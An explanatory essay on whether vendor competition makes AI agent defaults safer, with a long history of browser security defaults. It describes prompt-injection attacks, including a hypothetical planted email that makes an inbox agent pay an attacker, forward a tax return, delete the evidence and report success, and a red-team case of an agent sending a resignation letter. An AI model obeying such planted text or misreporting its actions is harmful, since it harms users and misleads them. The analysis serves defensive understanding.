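# Does market competition push AI agent vendors toward safer default settings?

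## What is a safer default, and why would competition affect it?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by clicking, running commands or sending messages, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. It counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside itself and cope with loosely worded instructions. Agent vendors, the companies that ship these products, have to decide how much an agent may do without the user's approval. The default is the setting a product has when the user changes nothing. A safer default limits what the agent can reach or do without approval, so that an error or attack does less harm.

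Competition between vendors could tighten these defaults or loosen them, and there are good reasons to expect either.

### One inbox, two defaults

A user tells an agent to sort the inbox and pay a supplier's invoice. One unread email is from an attacker posing as the supplier. In it, the attacker has included text telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks, and that it should pay the invoice into the new account, forward last year's tax return to an address in the email, and then delete the email.

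This is prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. The user's request and the contents of the inbox both reach the model as text, so the model has to work out which parts carry the user's authority. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack similar to the inbox case, which OpenAI found while attacking its own browser agent. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI retrained the model against such attacks but thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to go away entirely.

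Agents have become harder to fool since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside firm in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models with an automated check switched on. This is a strong result, but it covers only 72 scenarios, and an attacker who can write to millions of inboxes needs only a very low success rate.

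Under a loose default, the agent has the user's full login to their email and bank accounts and never asks for approval. If the attack works, the agent pays the attacker, forwards the tax return, deletes the email, and reports that it has sorted the inbox and paid the invoice. The user learns that the real supplier wasn't paid when that supplier sends a reminder.

Under a safer default, the agent works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, sites or systems a program can access. In this case, it can read and label mail and fill in a payment form. Before sending money or mail, it must show an approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent. The agent is as easy to fool as before, but if it tries to forward a tax return, the user now sees a prompt they had no reason to expect. The payment prompt shows an account number that the user can compare with the invoice. The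 hostile email also stays in the mailbox because the agent cannot delete anything.

### What the safer setting costs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how much time people spent supervising an agent and how many of its unrequested actions they blocked. The study had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds doing so and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. In another group, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participants, who got 10 prompts, spent 120 seconds on them, and blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. The two groups had only 34 and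 44 people, so the six-point difference may be due to chance.

Having to be present is a bigger burden on users than the twenty-two seconds a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before every file change and command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this a safe default but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

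When people click through prompts that frequently, they stop reading them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Observed behaviour looks worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so the exact gap between the testers and the check deserves some caution. The decline with repetition is consistent with research on security warnings.

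The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how safe a default is. An agent that asks only about the payment may protect the inbox owner better than one that also asks about every label. Sandboxes avoid prompt fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) adds that a sandbox contains an agent only if someone has configured it correctly.

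### Why the default matters more than the options

Default settings matter because most users never open the settings page and pick a stricter mode, even though any user can.

The broadest evidence comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019), which pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared uptake of an option when people got it unless they declined with uptake when they had to ask for it. Making the option the default raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing none and two showing the reverse. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts this variation with earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like". The 27-point figure averages very different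 decisions, so it is not a forecast for an agent's settings page. However, two patterns in the pooled data do carry over to agents. Defaults had a stronger effect in consumer choices and where people took the default as a recommendation.

Microsoft's experience with multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, is a closer comparison. Microsoft (2023) reports that 0.7% of monthly users of its business login service used the feature in 2017. The company then promoted the feature and made it free, but a year later the figure was still only 1.8%. In 2019 it turned the feature on by default for every new customer organisation, and more than 80% of them left it on. The earlier figures count users and this one counts organisations, so they are not directly comparable. Among existing customers who had never changed their security settings, more than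 94% kept the feature after Microsoft turned it on for them.

Users keep bad default settings as readily as good ones. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that under 5% had changed anything. Autosave was off because a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder and nobody had ever supplied the real values, but users assumed that Microsoft had a reason. Stahie (2025), in *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, reported a survey of 3,242 broadband customers in which 81% had kept the default administrator password on their router.

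People may keep a default because they like it or because they don't get around to changing it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these explanations. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it, 1.2% picked Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and two months later 46% of those who had accepted were still using it. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

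Programmers, many of whom use agents, are the exception. In Spool's sample they had often changed more than 40% of Word's settings. With coding agents, many of the changes reduce protection. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and filesystems, links 80 of the reports to users who had approved everything in advance because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. A strict default can therefore fail to protect users if it prompts them so often that they turn it off. The inbox owner is probably not a programmer, and so is likely to keep the vendor's default.

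Letting users write their own rules does not solve this problem. A third group in Yan's study set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the agent's requests and blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, a lower share than either of the other groups.

### Two opposed expectations

If vendors in effect make the decision, they need a reason to make it well. On one view, competition provides that reason because customers value security like any other quality. A vendor whose default stops an agent from paying a scammer wins customers, and its rivals have to match it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a version of this result for competing firms that build on a bought-in language model and bear the cost of its accidents. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in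 safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but that profit-maximising level may be well below what suits customers. Tsoy also assumes that safety investment makes the product no less useful, whereas an approval prompt does make it less useful in the moment.

Some practical evidence also supports this view. After Microsoft required a second login factor on its consumer accounts, account hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention rose by more than 5%, although many of its own teams had feared that users would hate the change. Agent vendors have also begun to advertise their security. Anthropic compared its test result with a 5.83% attack success rate for a model from its rival OpenAI, though it noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of the checking system.

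The opposite expectation is that competition makes defaults less safe, because users notice approval prompts more than the protection they provide. The inbox owner sees prompts every day and may never encounter an attacker. A rival that drops the prompts looks faster in any trial, and the vendor that keeps them loses sales for a benefit few customers see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Behavioural research partly supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race and, as its title indicates, links the unsafe choices to being behind. It also notes that in earlier studies the effect of competitive pressure depended on context.

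Anthropic's announcement could support either side of the argument, because it presents the automated check as safer than human review and also mentions that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. Competition can more easily encourage a change that improves both safety and speed than a safer setting that slows users down. Michael and Roesner (2026) suggest in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that such trade-offs are common. The five commercial agents they examined tended to offer automated AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, with little transparency about how those checks work.

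### Four conditions that may decide between them

Both expectations assume that vendors respond to what their customers want. They differ on what customers can see and act on, and on whether customers are the ones who get hurt.

Competition can reward a vendor for a safer agent only if buyers can tell that it is safer. Two agents can sort an inbox equally well in a trial without revealing which one would pay an attacker. Documentation often does not help either. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for only 9 of the 30 agents they studied.

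Competition pushes vendors toward safer defaults only if customers can easily switch products. An inbox owner who has lost the invoice money may know which product to avoid, but by then the agent may hold months of sorting rules, connected accounts and saved preferences that the owner would have to rebuild elsewhere. The harder that is, the less a vendor has to fear losing customers who have discovered an unsafe default.

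For competition to make defaults safer, some buyers have to demand it. An individual user accepts the product as sold, but a large company can test an agent before signing and make stricter settings a condition of the contract. This helps individual users if the vendor then changes the default for everyone, but not if it builds a separate version for that company.

Finally, the harm has to fall on the customer. The stolen payment does, and the customer will remember it. But if the tax return came from an accountant's inbox, the harm falls on a client who never chose the agent, may not learn how the document got out, and has no subscription to cancel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, in which companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. In Tsoy's model, the company that supplies the underlying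 language model may also invest too little in safety, even when the firms that build on it compete hard, because it does not receive the full value of preventing accidents.

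## Did users leave Internet Explorer because it was insecure?

The browser market of the early 2000s is a good test of whether users reward security, because switching was easy and attackers who got in through a browser usually stole from the person using it. Home users could download a rival to Microsoft's Internet Explorer for free and install it in minutes. In June 2004, a well-publicised attack gave them a reason to switch. Over the next six months, Internet Explorer's market share fell by about four or five percentage points from near 95%. Security was part of the reason, but it probably would not have been enough without a good alternative.

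### ActiveX and a browser with no serious rival

Internet Explorer came with Windows, and by the end of the 1990s it had overtaken Netscape, the early market leader. Microsoft released version 6 in August 2001 and did not release version 7 until October 2006. In 2003 the company said it would stop issuing the browser separately from Windows, so users would have to wait for the next version of Windows to get a new browser. Microsoft was under little competitive pressure to release one sooner. According to CRN's *IE's Market Share Drops, Security Gaffes To Blame*, Internet Explorer had held more than 95% of the market for the two years before the summer of 2004.

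Much of Internet Explorer's security trouble came from ActiveX, a Microsoft system that let web pages install and run small programs called controls. Controls made it easy to add multimedia to a site, but they had unrestricted access to the computer. By default, a page could start installing a control as soon as it opened, and the only safeguard was a dialog asking the user to agree.

A developer on the browser team explained in Microsoft's *XP SP2 RC1* how sites got around that dialog. If the user clicked "No", the page displayed a message telling them to install the control, then showed the same dialog again. The user could not close the browser or leave the page until they answered, and most people eventually clicked "Yes". Users of coding agents also stop reading prompts when there are too many, but in Internet Explorer the attacker decided how many appeared.

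Some attacks did not need the user's consent. Internet Explorer sorted content into zones and gave high trust to files already on the user's computer. If an attacker could make the browser treat a web page as a local file, the page could run programs without asking the user.

### Download.Ject and what US-CERT advised

The Download.Ject attack did this in June 2004. *IE Flaws Boost Browser Switching* (Broersma, 2004) reported that the attackers broke into Microsoft web servers at several high-profile sites and used them to spread malicious code to visitors. Avoiding disreputable sites therefore did not protect users.

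The flaw involved frames, which are sections of a page that can each load content from a different address. The attacker's page opened a dialog box from a frame and then redirected the frame to a file on the visitor's own computer. Internet Explorer still used the frame's old address when it checked what the attacker's script could access. The script could then take over the frame and run with the permissions given to local files, which let it install software such as keyloggers, which record what the user types.

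The flaw had been public since 3 June. Microsoft learned of the attack on 24 June. It first worked with police and internet providers to shut down the server in Russia that it had identified as the source, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Interim Fix Released for Critical IE Flaw* (2004). On 2 July it released a temporary fix that turned off one of the controls the attackers relied on.

Meanwhile US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, had updated its technical note on the flaw, the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004). The note advised that it was "possible to reduce exposure to these vulnerabilities by using a different web browser", especially for untrusted pages. In the final version, this advice is the last of seven measures, after others such as installing the patch, disabling scripts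 and ActiveX, and updating anti-virus software. It comes with warnings that some sites might not work properly in another browser and that Internet Explorer would remain part of Windows, where other programs could still use it.

US-CERT's alert for the general public was milder still. In *Important Internet Explorer Update Available*, Manion (2004) told people to install Microsoft's update and tighten their settings, but did not mention other browsers.

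The press made the advice sound much stronger than it was. Naraine (2004) reported that US-CERT was warning people to stop using Internet Explorer. Mozilla, the non-profit developing the rival browser Firefox, made the same claim in *Browsers Matter*. Many people who switched were probably acting on a recommendation that US-CERT had not quite made.

### How many people left

On the day US-CERT added the line about other browsers, Firefox downloads doubled to more than 200,000, by Mozilla's count. Daily downloads then stayed at three to five times their earlier level. But many people download a browser and never make it their main one, so usage figures are a better measure of how many switched.

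The most cited figures came from WebSideStory, which measured traffic for website owners. Among visitors to top e-commerce and corporate sites, Microsoft's share fell from 95.6% in June to 93.7% in September, while the share of Mozilla-family browsers rose from 3.5% to 5.2% (Hamm 2004, *A Firefox in IE's Henhouse*). OneStat, a Dutch firm, found a larger shift in a sample of 2 million visitors to sites in 100 countries. Internet Explorer fell from about 94% in May to 88.9% in November, while Mozilla browsers rose from 2.1% to 7.4% (Hicks 2004, *Another Survey Says Mozilla Up, IE Down*).

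The two firms argued in public about whose numbers were right. InternetNews' *Debate Swirls Around Browser Market Share* suggests that the numbers differed because WebSideStory published figures only for US users. A third firm, Omniture, measured worldwide, as OneStat did, and got similar results, so Firefox was probably growing faster outside the United States.

WebSideStory reported Internet Explorer usage often enough to show when people left. The table below combines the figures from CRN, Daily Research News Online's *Competition For Internet Explorer* (2004) and Hicks's *Internet Explorer Use Keeps Falling* (2005).

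| Period | Main event | Share lost by Internet Explorer (percentage points) | Average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June to 9 July 2004 | Download.Ject and the US-CERT advice | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| 9 July to 8 October | Microsoft's security update for Windows XP | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 8 October to 5 November | None comparable | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 5 November to 3 December | Release of Firefox 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.27 |
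| 3 December to 14 January 2005 | First weeks of Firefox 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Internet Explorer lost users about as quickly after a finished rival launched as it had during the attack. The losses after the launch also lasted longer, whereas the rate of loss after the attack fell by roughly three quarters once the attack was no longer in the news.

Even the first drop is not entirely due to Download.Ject. eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* (2004) dates the start of the decline to the beginning of June, about three weeks before the attack made news. The flaw was public by then, so security worries may still have played a part. But the flaw cannot explain the fall of almost one point that OneStat recorded between January and late May.

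Internet Explorer's decline continued for years. *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (Bekker, 2005) reported that WebSideStory had measured Internet Explorer's share at just below 90% and Firefox's at 5.69% by early March 2005. By late 2008, another firm, Net Applications, put Internet Explorer at about 70% and Firefox at about 20%. Version 6 alone still had almost 39% in September 2008, nearly two years after Microsoft had released a free and safer successor. Businesses were especially slow to upgrade. In one survey, 55% of companies were still using version 6 in December 2007. These users could have had better security without changing vendor, but they had not upgraded.

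### Security, tabs and enthusiasts

Usage figures show which browser people ran but not why they chose it, and Firefox had several attractions besides security. Hicks (2004), in *Internet Explorer Loses More Market Share*, mentions tabs, which let users keep several pages open in one window, and automatic pop-up blocking. Hamm credited Firefox's speed as well as its relative freedom from security problems.

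Firefox's promoters thought that security would attract users. A flyer titled *Rediscover the web* calls the browser "faster, safer and easier to use" and says that recent attacks had made Internet Explorer unsafe. It then lists tabs, pop-up blocking and built-in search. Mozilla's *Browsers Matter* made a fuller case based largely on Firefox's safer default, which stopped websites from installing or running programs on a user's computer without the user's agreement. It admitted that such policies were somewhat inconvenient, like having to carry a house key. This is good evidence that Mozilla expected users to care about security, but weaker evidence that security made them switch.

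Geoff Johnston, the WebSideStory analyst who followed the figures, thought it took both the security problems and the arrival of excellent alternatives to make users leave. "I don't think that just one of those would have done it," he told CRN. The browser's history supports him. Internet Explorer had been full of security holes for years, yet WebSideStory had measured its share at around 95.5% since July 2002. Mozilla and Opera, a smaller commercial rival, had long offered pop-up blocking without taking many users from it. In 2004, users had both a frightening attack to worry about and an alternative browser that ordinary people could comfortably use.

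Johnston also doubted that the early switchers were typical. He suspected that many were fans of open-source software or the old Netscape who had been waiting for an excuse to switch. The blog ongoing (2004) described its readers as unusually geeky and security-conscious, and by the second week of July it had more visits from Mozilla browsers than from Internet Explorer. At W3Schools, a tutorial site for web developers, Mozilla's share reached 16.6% in September, about three times WebSideStory's figure.

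Such people were better placed than most to judge a browser's security. They could read the flaw counts from the security firm Secunia that Broersma reported in July 2004. Secunia had collected 38 advisories for Internet Explorer 6 since the start of 2003 and rated 42% of them highly or extremely critical. Mozilla had 11, none rated above moderately critical. Such counts are biased against the most popular product, because attackers and researchers spend more time on it. The difference in severity is harder to explain by popularity, since Mozilla, unlike Internet Explorer, had no ActiveX and gave no extra trust to local files.

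Enthusiasts then did much of the promotion. Mozilla launched a volunteer campaign called Spread Firefox in September, and supporters held launch parties and donated money for an advertisement in the *New York Times*. Firefox 1.0 reached 5 million downloads in under two weeks. The campaigners also told friends and relatives that Internet Explorer was unsafe, which most users could otherwise have learned only by being attacked. Marketing and security are therefore not rival explanations, though they are often treated that way.

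Employees had less choice because many companies had built internal systems that worked only in Internet Explorer, and Broersma found these companies reluctant to drop it. WebSideStory regularly saw the browser's share dip by one or two percentage points at weekends, which it attributed to people using other browsers at home.

### What moved Microsoft

Microsoft made its first big commitment to security well before Firefox was a threat. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee the Trustworthy Computing memo, which The Register reprinted in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and to make products secure "right out of the box", which meant safer defaults. He cited the previous year's computer viruses and terrorist attacks. Commercially, he worried that customers would not adopt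 .NET, Microsoft's new software platform, unless they trusted it.

*Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quoted an industry analyst who said that Microsoft's users had complained loudly about security for quite some time. Few were about to switch browsers, but they could put off buying Microsoft's newer products. Gates gave the example of a corporation that was slow to move its business online because it didn't trust the technology.

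The next step was Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP that Microsoft released in August 2004. Microsoft (2003) had announced its main protections, including defences against malicious web pages, in October 2003, when Internet Explorer's share was steady. That was eight months before the Download.Ject attack and more than a year before Firefox 1.0, so neither could have prompted them. The pressure at the time came from worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. CRN's *Microsoft Launches Security Offensive* describes customers and business partners as increasingly frustrated after two worms, Blaster and SoBig, exploited holes in Microsoft's software.

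The update changed the defaults that attackers had relied on. Internet Explorer would no longer run unsigned ActiveX controls (those without a digital signature identifying their publisher) unless the user allowed them (Andersen and Abella, *Part 5*, 2004). When a page tried to start an installation by itself, the browser blocked it and showed a notice that the user could ignore, which put an end to the repeated dialogs. The update also disabled scripts and ActiveX controls in the trusted local zone. In 2005 Microsoft claimed that people with the update were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malicious software than people on earlier versions of Windows XP (InternetNews, *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?*, 2005). Some of that gap may exist because more careful users installed the update first.

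Rivalry is a better explanation for the pop-up blocker in the same update. Microsoft had left it off in an early test version, then turned it on by default in March 2004, although advertisers were bound to object. Microsoft said it had acted on customer feedback (Naraine, 2004, *Windows XP SP2 Turns 'On' Pop-up Blocking*). Those customers could see pop-ups every day and could also see that Mozilla and Opera blocked them, but almost none of them could compare how two browsers handled trusted zones.

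Large customers did want the less visible protections. Microsoft's *Gates Highlights Progress on Security, Outlines Next Steps for Continued Innovation* (2005) reported that 77% of 800 business customers had committed to installing the update within six months. Merrill Lynch, citing security, was installing it on more than 50,000 computers. But *IE for WinXP SP2 Explained* (Kaminski, 2004) noted that Microsoft did not offer the safer browser for older versions of Windows. Anyone still using those versions had to buy a newer one or switch browsers. A company worried about losing browser users would have had more reason to offer them the safer browser too.

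Firefox had its clearest effect on the timing of Internet Explorer 7. In November 2004 Microsoft still planned to release its next browser with the next Windows in 2006. In February 2005, three months after Firefox 1.0, Gates announced that Windows XP users would get a new version without waiting for the next Windows. In *IE7*, Dean Hachamovitch, the head of the browser team, wrote that customers, analysts and business partners had welcomed the earlier update but wanted "more, sooner". He did not mention Firefox, but one of his readers doubted that there would have been a new version without it. Another reader had just added Firefox to the standard setup of every computer at work, but kept Internet Explorer because the company's webmail looked better in it.

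In *Bill Gates*, a speech given when Internet Explorer 7 was nearly finished, Gates (2006) conceded that "we waited too long for a browser release". He described security as probably the biggest area of investment in the new version. Besides having tabs, it would warn users about fraudulent websites and could run with restricted rights so that a successful attack did less damage.

Microsoft had been working on browser security since at least 2003, so it would probably have built most of those protections anyway. Without Firefox, however, Windows XP users would probably have had to buy a new version of Windows to get them. Businesses had been complaining about security since before the 2002 memo, and for three years Microsoft had responded on its own schedule, but by early 2005 some of those businesses were installing a competitor's browser.

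## Which browser protections spread through competition, and which lagged?

By late 2006 Microsoft had to compete for browser users again, and two years later Google entered the market with Chrome. If competition makes defaults safer, a protection that one browser turned on should have spread quickly to the others. Some protections spread within a year or two, but Mozilla took at least eight years to match Chrome's sandbox. Chrome is now the most widely used browser, and it still accepts tracking cookies that Safari and Firefox block.

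In most cases, protections spread when users didn't notice them and websites kept working, and stalled when they broke sites or cut revenue. But vendors accepted damage to other companies' websites and advertising more readily than damage to their own products.

The table shows which major browser first turned each protection on for ordinary users, and when its main rivals followed.

| Protection | First on by default | Main rivals | Main cost |
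|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing warnings | Firefox, October 2006 | Chrome, September 2008; Safari, November 2008 | Occasional false alarms |
| Sandbox for web pages | Chrome, 2008 | Safari, July 2011; Firefox, in stages in 2016 and 2017 | Rebuilding the browser |
| Silent updates | Chrome, 2008 | Opera, August 2009; Firefox, August 2012 | Less control for companies; broken add-ons |
| Flash blocked until the user allows it | Safari, September 2016 | Chrome, in stages from December 2016; Microsoft Edge, April 2017; Firefox, August 2017 | Broken videos and games |
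| "Not secure" label on all unencrypted pages | Chrome, July 2018 | Safari, March 2019; Firefox, October 2019 | Websites had to add encryption |
| Blocking of third-party tracking cookies | Safari, in stages from 2017 | Firefox, September 2019; Chrome dropped its plan | Advertising revenue |
| "Do Not Track" signal | Internet Explorer 10, 2012 | None; Microsoft withdrew the default in 2015 | Advertising revenue, had websites complied |

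Phishing warnings were the easiest protection to copy. Phishing sites imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. Firefox 2 regularly downloaded a list of known phishing addresses and showed a warning if the user opened one. Internet Explorer 7, released the same month, had a similar filter but asked users whether to turn it on. Google supplied Firefox's list, and Apple used the same service when it added warnings to Safari. Mozilla and Apple didn't have to find the phishing sites themselves, and honest websites didn't have to change anything. Google provided the list for Safari even after launching its own browser, Chrome, so competition explains only part of the spread.

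### Did people choose Chrome for its sandbox?

Chrome's sandbox separated the code that displays web pages from the rest of the browser. That code could not open or change the user's files and had to go through a more trusted part of Chrome for anything it needed. An attacker who found a flaw in how Chrome displayed pages therefore needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista had a weaker sandbox that limited what an attacker could change on the computer but not what they could read.

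Google announced Chrome in September 2008 with a 38-page comic that explained the sandbox along with a fast new engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and a single box for both addresses and searches. Later advertising focused on speed. In a 2010 video, Google raced Chrome's page loading against a potato fired from a gun.

Chrome reached about 1% of browser use soon after its launch, fell to 0.69% in October, and was back above 1% by December. It had a sandbox throughout, so the sandbox was not enough to keep everyone who tried the browser. The sandbox may have helped Chrome's reputation with experts, because entrants at the 2009 Pwn2Own hacking contest broke into Safari, Firefox and Internet Explorer but not Chrome. Enthusiasts had persuaded friends and relatives to install Firefox a few years earlier, and some probably did the same for Chrome. But Chrome's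 growth is poor evidence of what users wanted from a browser, because Google also advertised it on its own home page, paid other software makers to include it in their installers, and later made it the default browser on Android phones.

Apple and Mozilla both released browsers with much faster JavaScript engines in June 2009, nine months after Chrome's launch, although Mozilla had started work on its engine earlier. Apple took nearly three years to ship a sandbox comparable to Chrome's, and Mozilla took at least eight. Both companies seem to have worried more about losing users over speed than over security.

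The sandbox was also much harder to build. Firefox ran web pages, its own menus and users' add-ons in one process, and many add-ons relied on direct access to all of it. Separating the parts meant rebuilding the browser and eventually dropping the old add-ons, which were one of the main reasons people used Firefox. Users would hardly have noticed the sandbox itself, and websites would have worked as before, but Mozilla would have had to spend engineering time and give up features.

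### How silent updates changed patching

A fix protects only the people who install it. Shortly before Chrome's launch, Google (2008) reported on a study that tracked browser versions over 18 months. At best, 83.3% of Firefox users had all current patches, compared with 56.1% for Opera and 47.6% for Internet Explorer.

Chrome checked for updates every five hours, according to Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera*. It downloaded them without asking and applied them when the user restarted the browser. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's web server logs to compare this method with those of three rivals. Within 21 days of a new version's release, 97% of active Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Dark Reading raised the question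 of bias. The logs also missed installed browsers that nobody was using.

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones*, avoided both problems by using records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. They followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, four of them browsers, from 2008 to 2012. For each group of vulnerabilities that a vendor fixed together, they measured how long it took for half of the affected computers to get the patch. The median time was 15 days for Chrome, 36 for Firefox, 123 for Safari and 228 for Opera.

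Silent updates account for only part of Chrome's lead. Across all ten programs, half of the affected computers were patched within 27 days when updates were silent and 41 days when they were manual. For Firefox alone, the figures were 20 and 26 days, although only 2.7% of the Firefox versions in the study updated silently. Opera introduced automatic updates in August 2009 and was still the slowest of the four browsers to be patched, though two thirds of its versions in the study lacked them.

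Even Chrome took 246 days to patch 90% of affected computers, because many people had old copies that they had stopped using. These copies are still a risk. Nappa and colleagues built two attacks that made a computer run a forgotten, unpatched program. Slow patching also leaves computers exposed, because typically no more than 14% of affected computers had the patch by the time an exploit for a vulnerability appeared.

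Mozilla did not make Firefox updates silent until August 2012, although competition should favour silent updates because they make a product safer and less annoying. Google had also made its updating software freely available by 2009, according to Computerwoche's *Apple, Opera slammed over browser patch regimes*. A new version of Firefox could disable a user's add-ons, and companies wanted to test each version against their internal systems before installing it. Nappa and colleagues note that company administrators commonly turn automatic updates off. In January 2012, Mozilla began offering organisations a version that changed less often, which gave them an alternative before it made updates silent for everyone else.

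### Flash, encryption and power over websites

Browser makers could not fix plug-ins, which are other companies' programs that display content inside a web page. Adobe's Flash was the most important, and for years most online video and games depended on it. Chrome at first ran plug-ins outside its sandbox because many would not have worked inside it. In the data collected by Nappa and colleagues, the typical Flash vulnerability affected about a million computers, and the patch took 247 days to reach half of them. For only 59% of the groups of Flash vulnerabilities did half of the affected computers get the patch before the study ended.

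Competition between browsers probably delayed the blocking of Flash, because a browser that blocked it in 2008 would have lost users to one that still played their videos. Apple could refuse to allow Flash on the iPhone because the phone was new and people wanted it anyway. Websites that wanted iPhone visitors then had to build pages that worked without Flash. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, also developed a way for pages to play video without a plug-in. Because of these changes, blocking Flash broke much less by 2016, and the main browsers all began blocking it within a year of one another. In 2017 Adobe, working with the browser vendors, announced that it would end Flash in 2020.

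Unencrypted pages were another problem that only websites could fix. Anyone on the same network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter them. A browser can warn its users, but if no other browser does, they may think the browser is broken or find it irritating. They gain little from the warning unless the website adds encryption.

Google could push websites to adopt encryption. In 2014 it began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In January 2017 Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and Firefox added a warning on password pages the same month. Chrome extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. By then this was safe because 81 of the 100 most popular websites already used encryption by default. Since late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that Mozilla helped to found, had also been giving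 away the certificates that sites need for encryption.

Websites complied because they needed Google's search traffic and could not risk driving away Chrome's users. The same warning in a small browser would have had much less effect. In this case, Google's market power made the web safer, and competition from other browsers contributed little.

### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser and receives again on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from another site whose content appears on the page, usually an advertiser's. Suppose a news site and a shoe shop both show adverts from the same advertising company. The browser sends the company its cookie from both sites, so the company can tell that someone who read about knee pain also looked at running shoes.

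Blocking these cookies also improves security. Apple's browser engineers explained in WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* that it prevents a technique for secretly detecting which sites a visitor has logged in to, and stops some attacks in which one site uses a visitor's login to send forged requests to another.

Apple introduced its current tracking restrictions in 2017 and tightened them until Safari blocked all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Mozilla blocked cookies from a list of known trackers, starting with new Firefox users in June 2019. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Firefox blocks third-party tracking cookies and cryptominers by default* (2019) reported that just over 20% of users already had the protection when Mozilla turned it on for everyone that September.

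Google responded four months later in Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020). It acknowledged that users were demanding more privacy and said it intended to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. But it argued that simply blocking them, as some rivals had, would take revenue from websites and push advertisers toward fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its combination of settings and features. Google wanted to develop replacements first, called Privacy Sandbox, that would let advertisers target adverts and measure results with less tracking of individuals.

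The argument about workarounds had some merit. WebKit reported that when Apple limited cookies, tracking companies moved their identifiers to other browser storage. Apple then restricted that storage too, so workarounds were a reason to keep adding protections and not necessarily a reason to wait. Daring Fireball's *Safari Now Has Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking* (2020) expressed the suspicion that Google could move much faster "if they really wanted to".

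Google missed its deadline, which slipped to the second half of 2024 and then to early 2025 (Fortune, 2024). In July 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies and let users choose through a prompt. In April 2025 it announced that it would drop the prompt too (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). That October, Google said it would retire most of the replacements because few companies had adopted them (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

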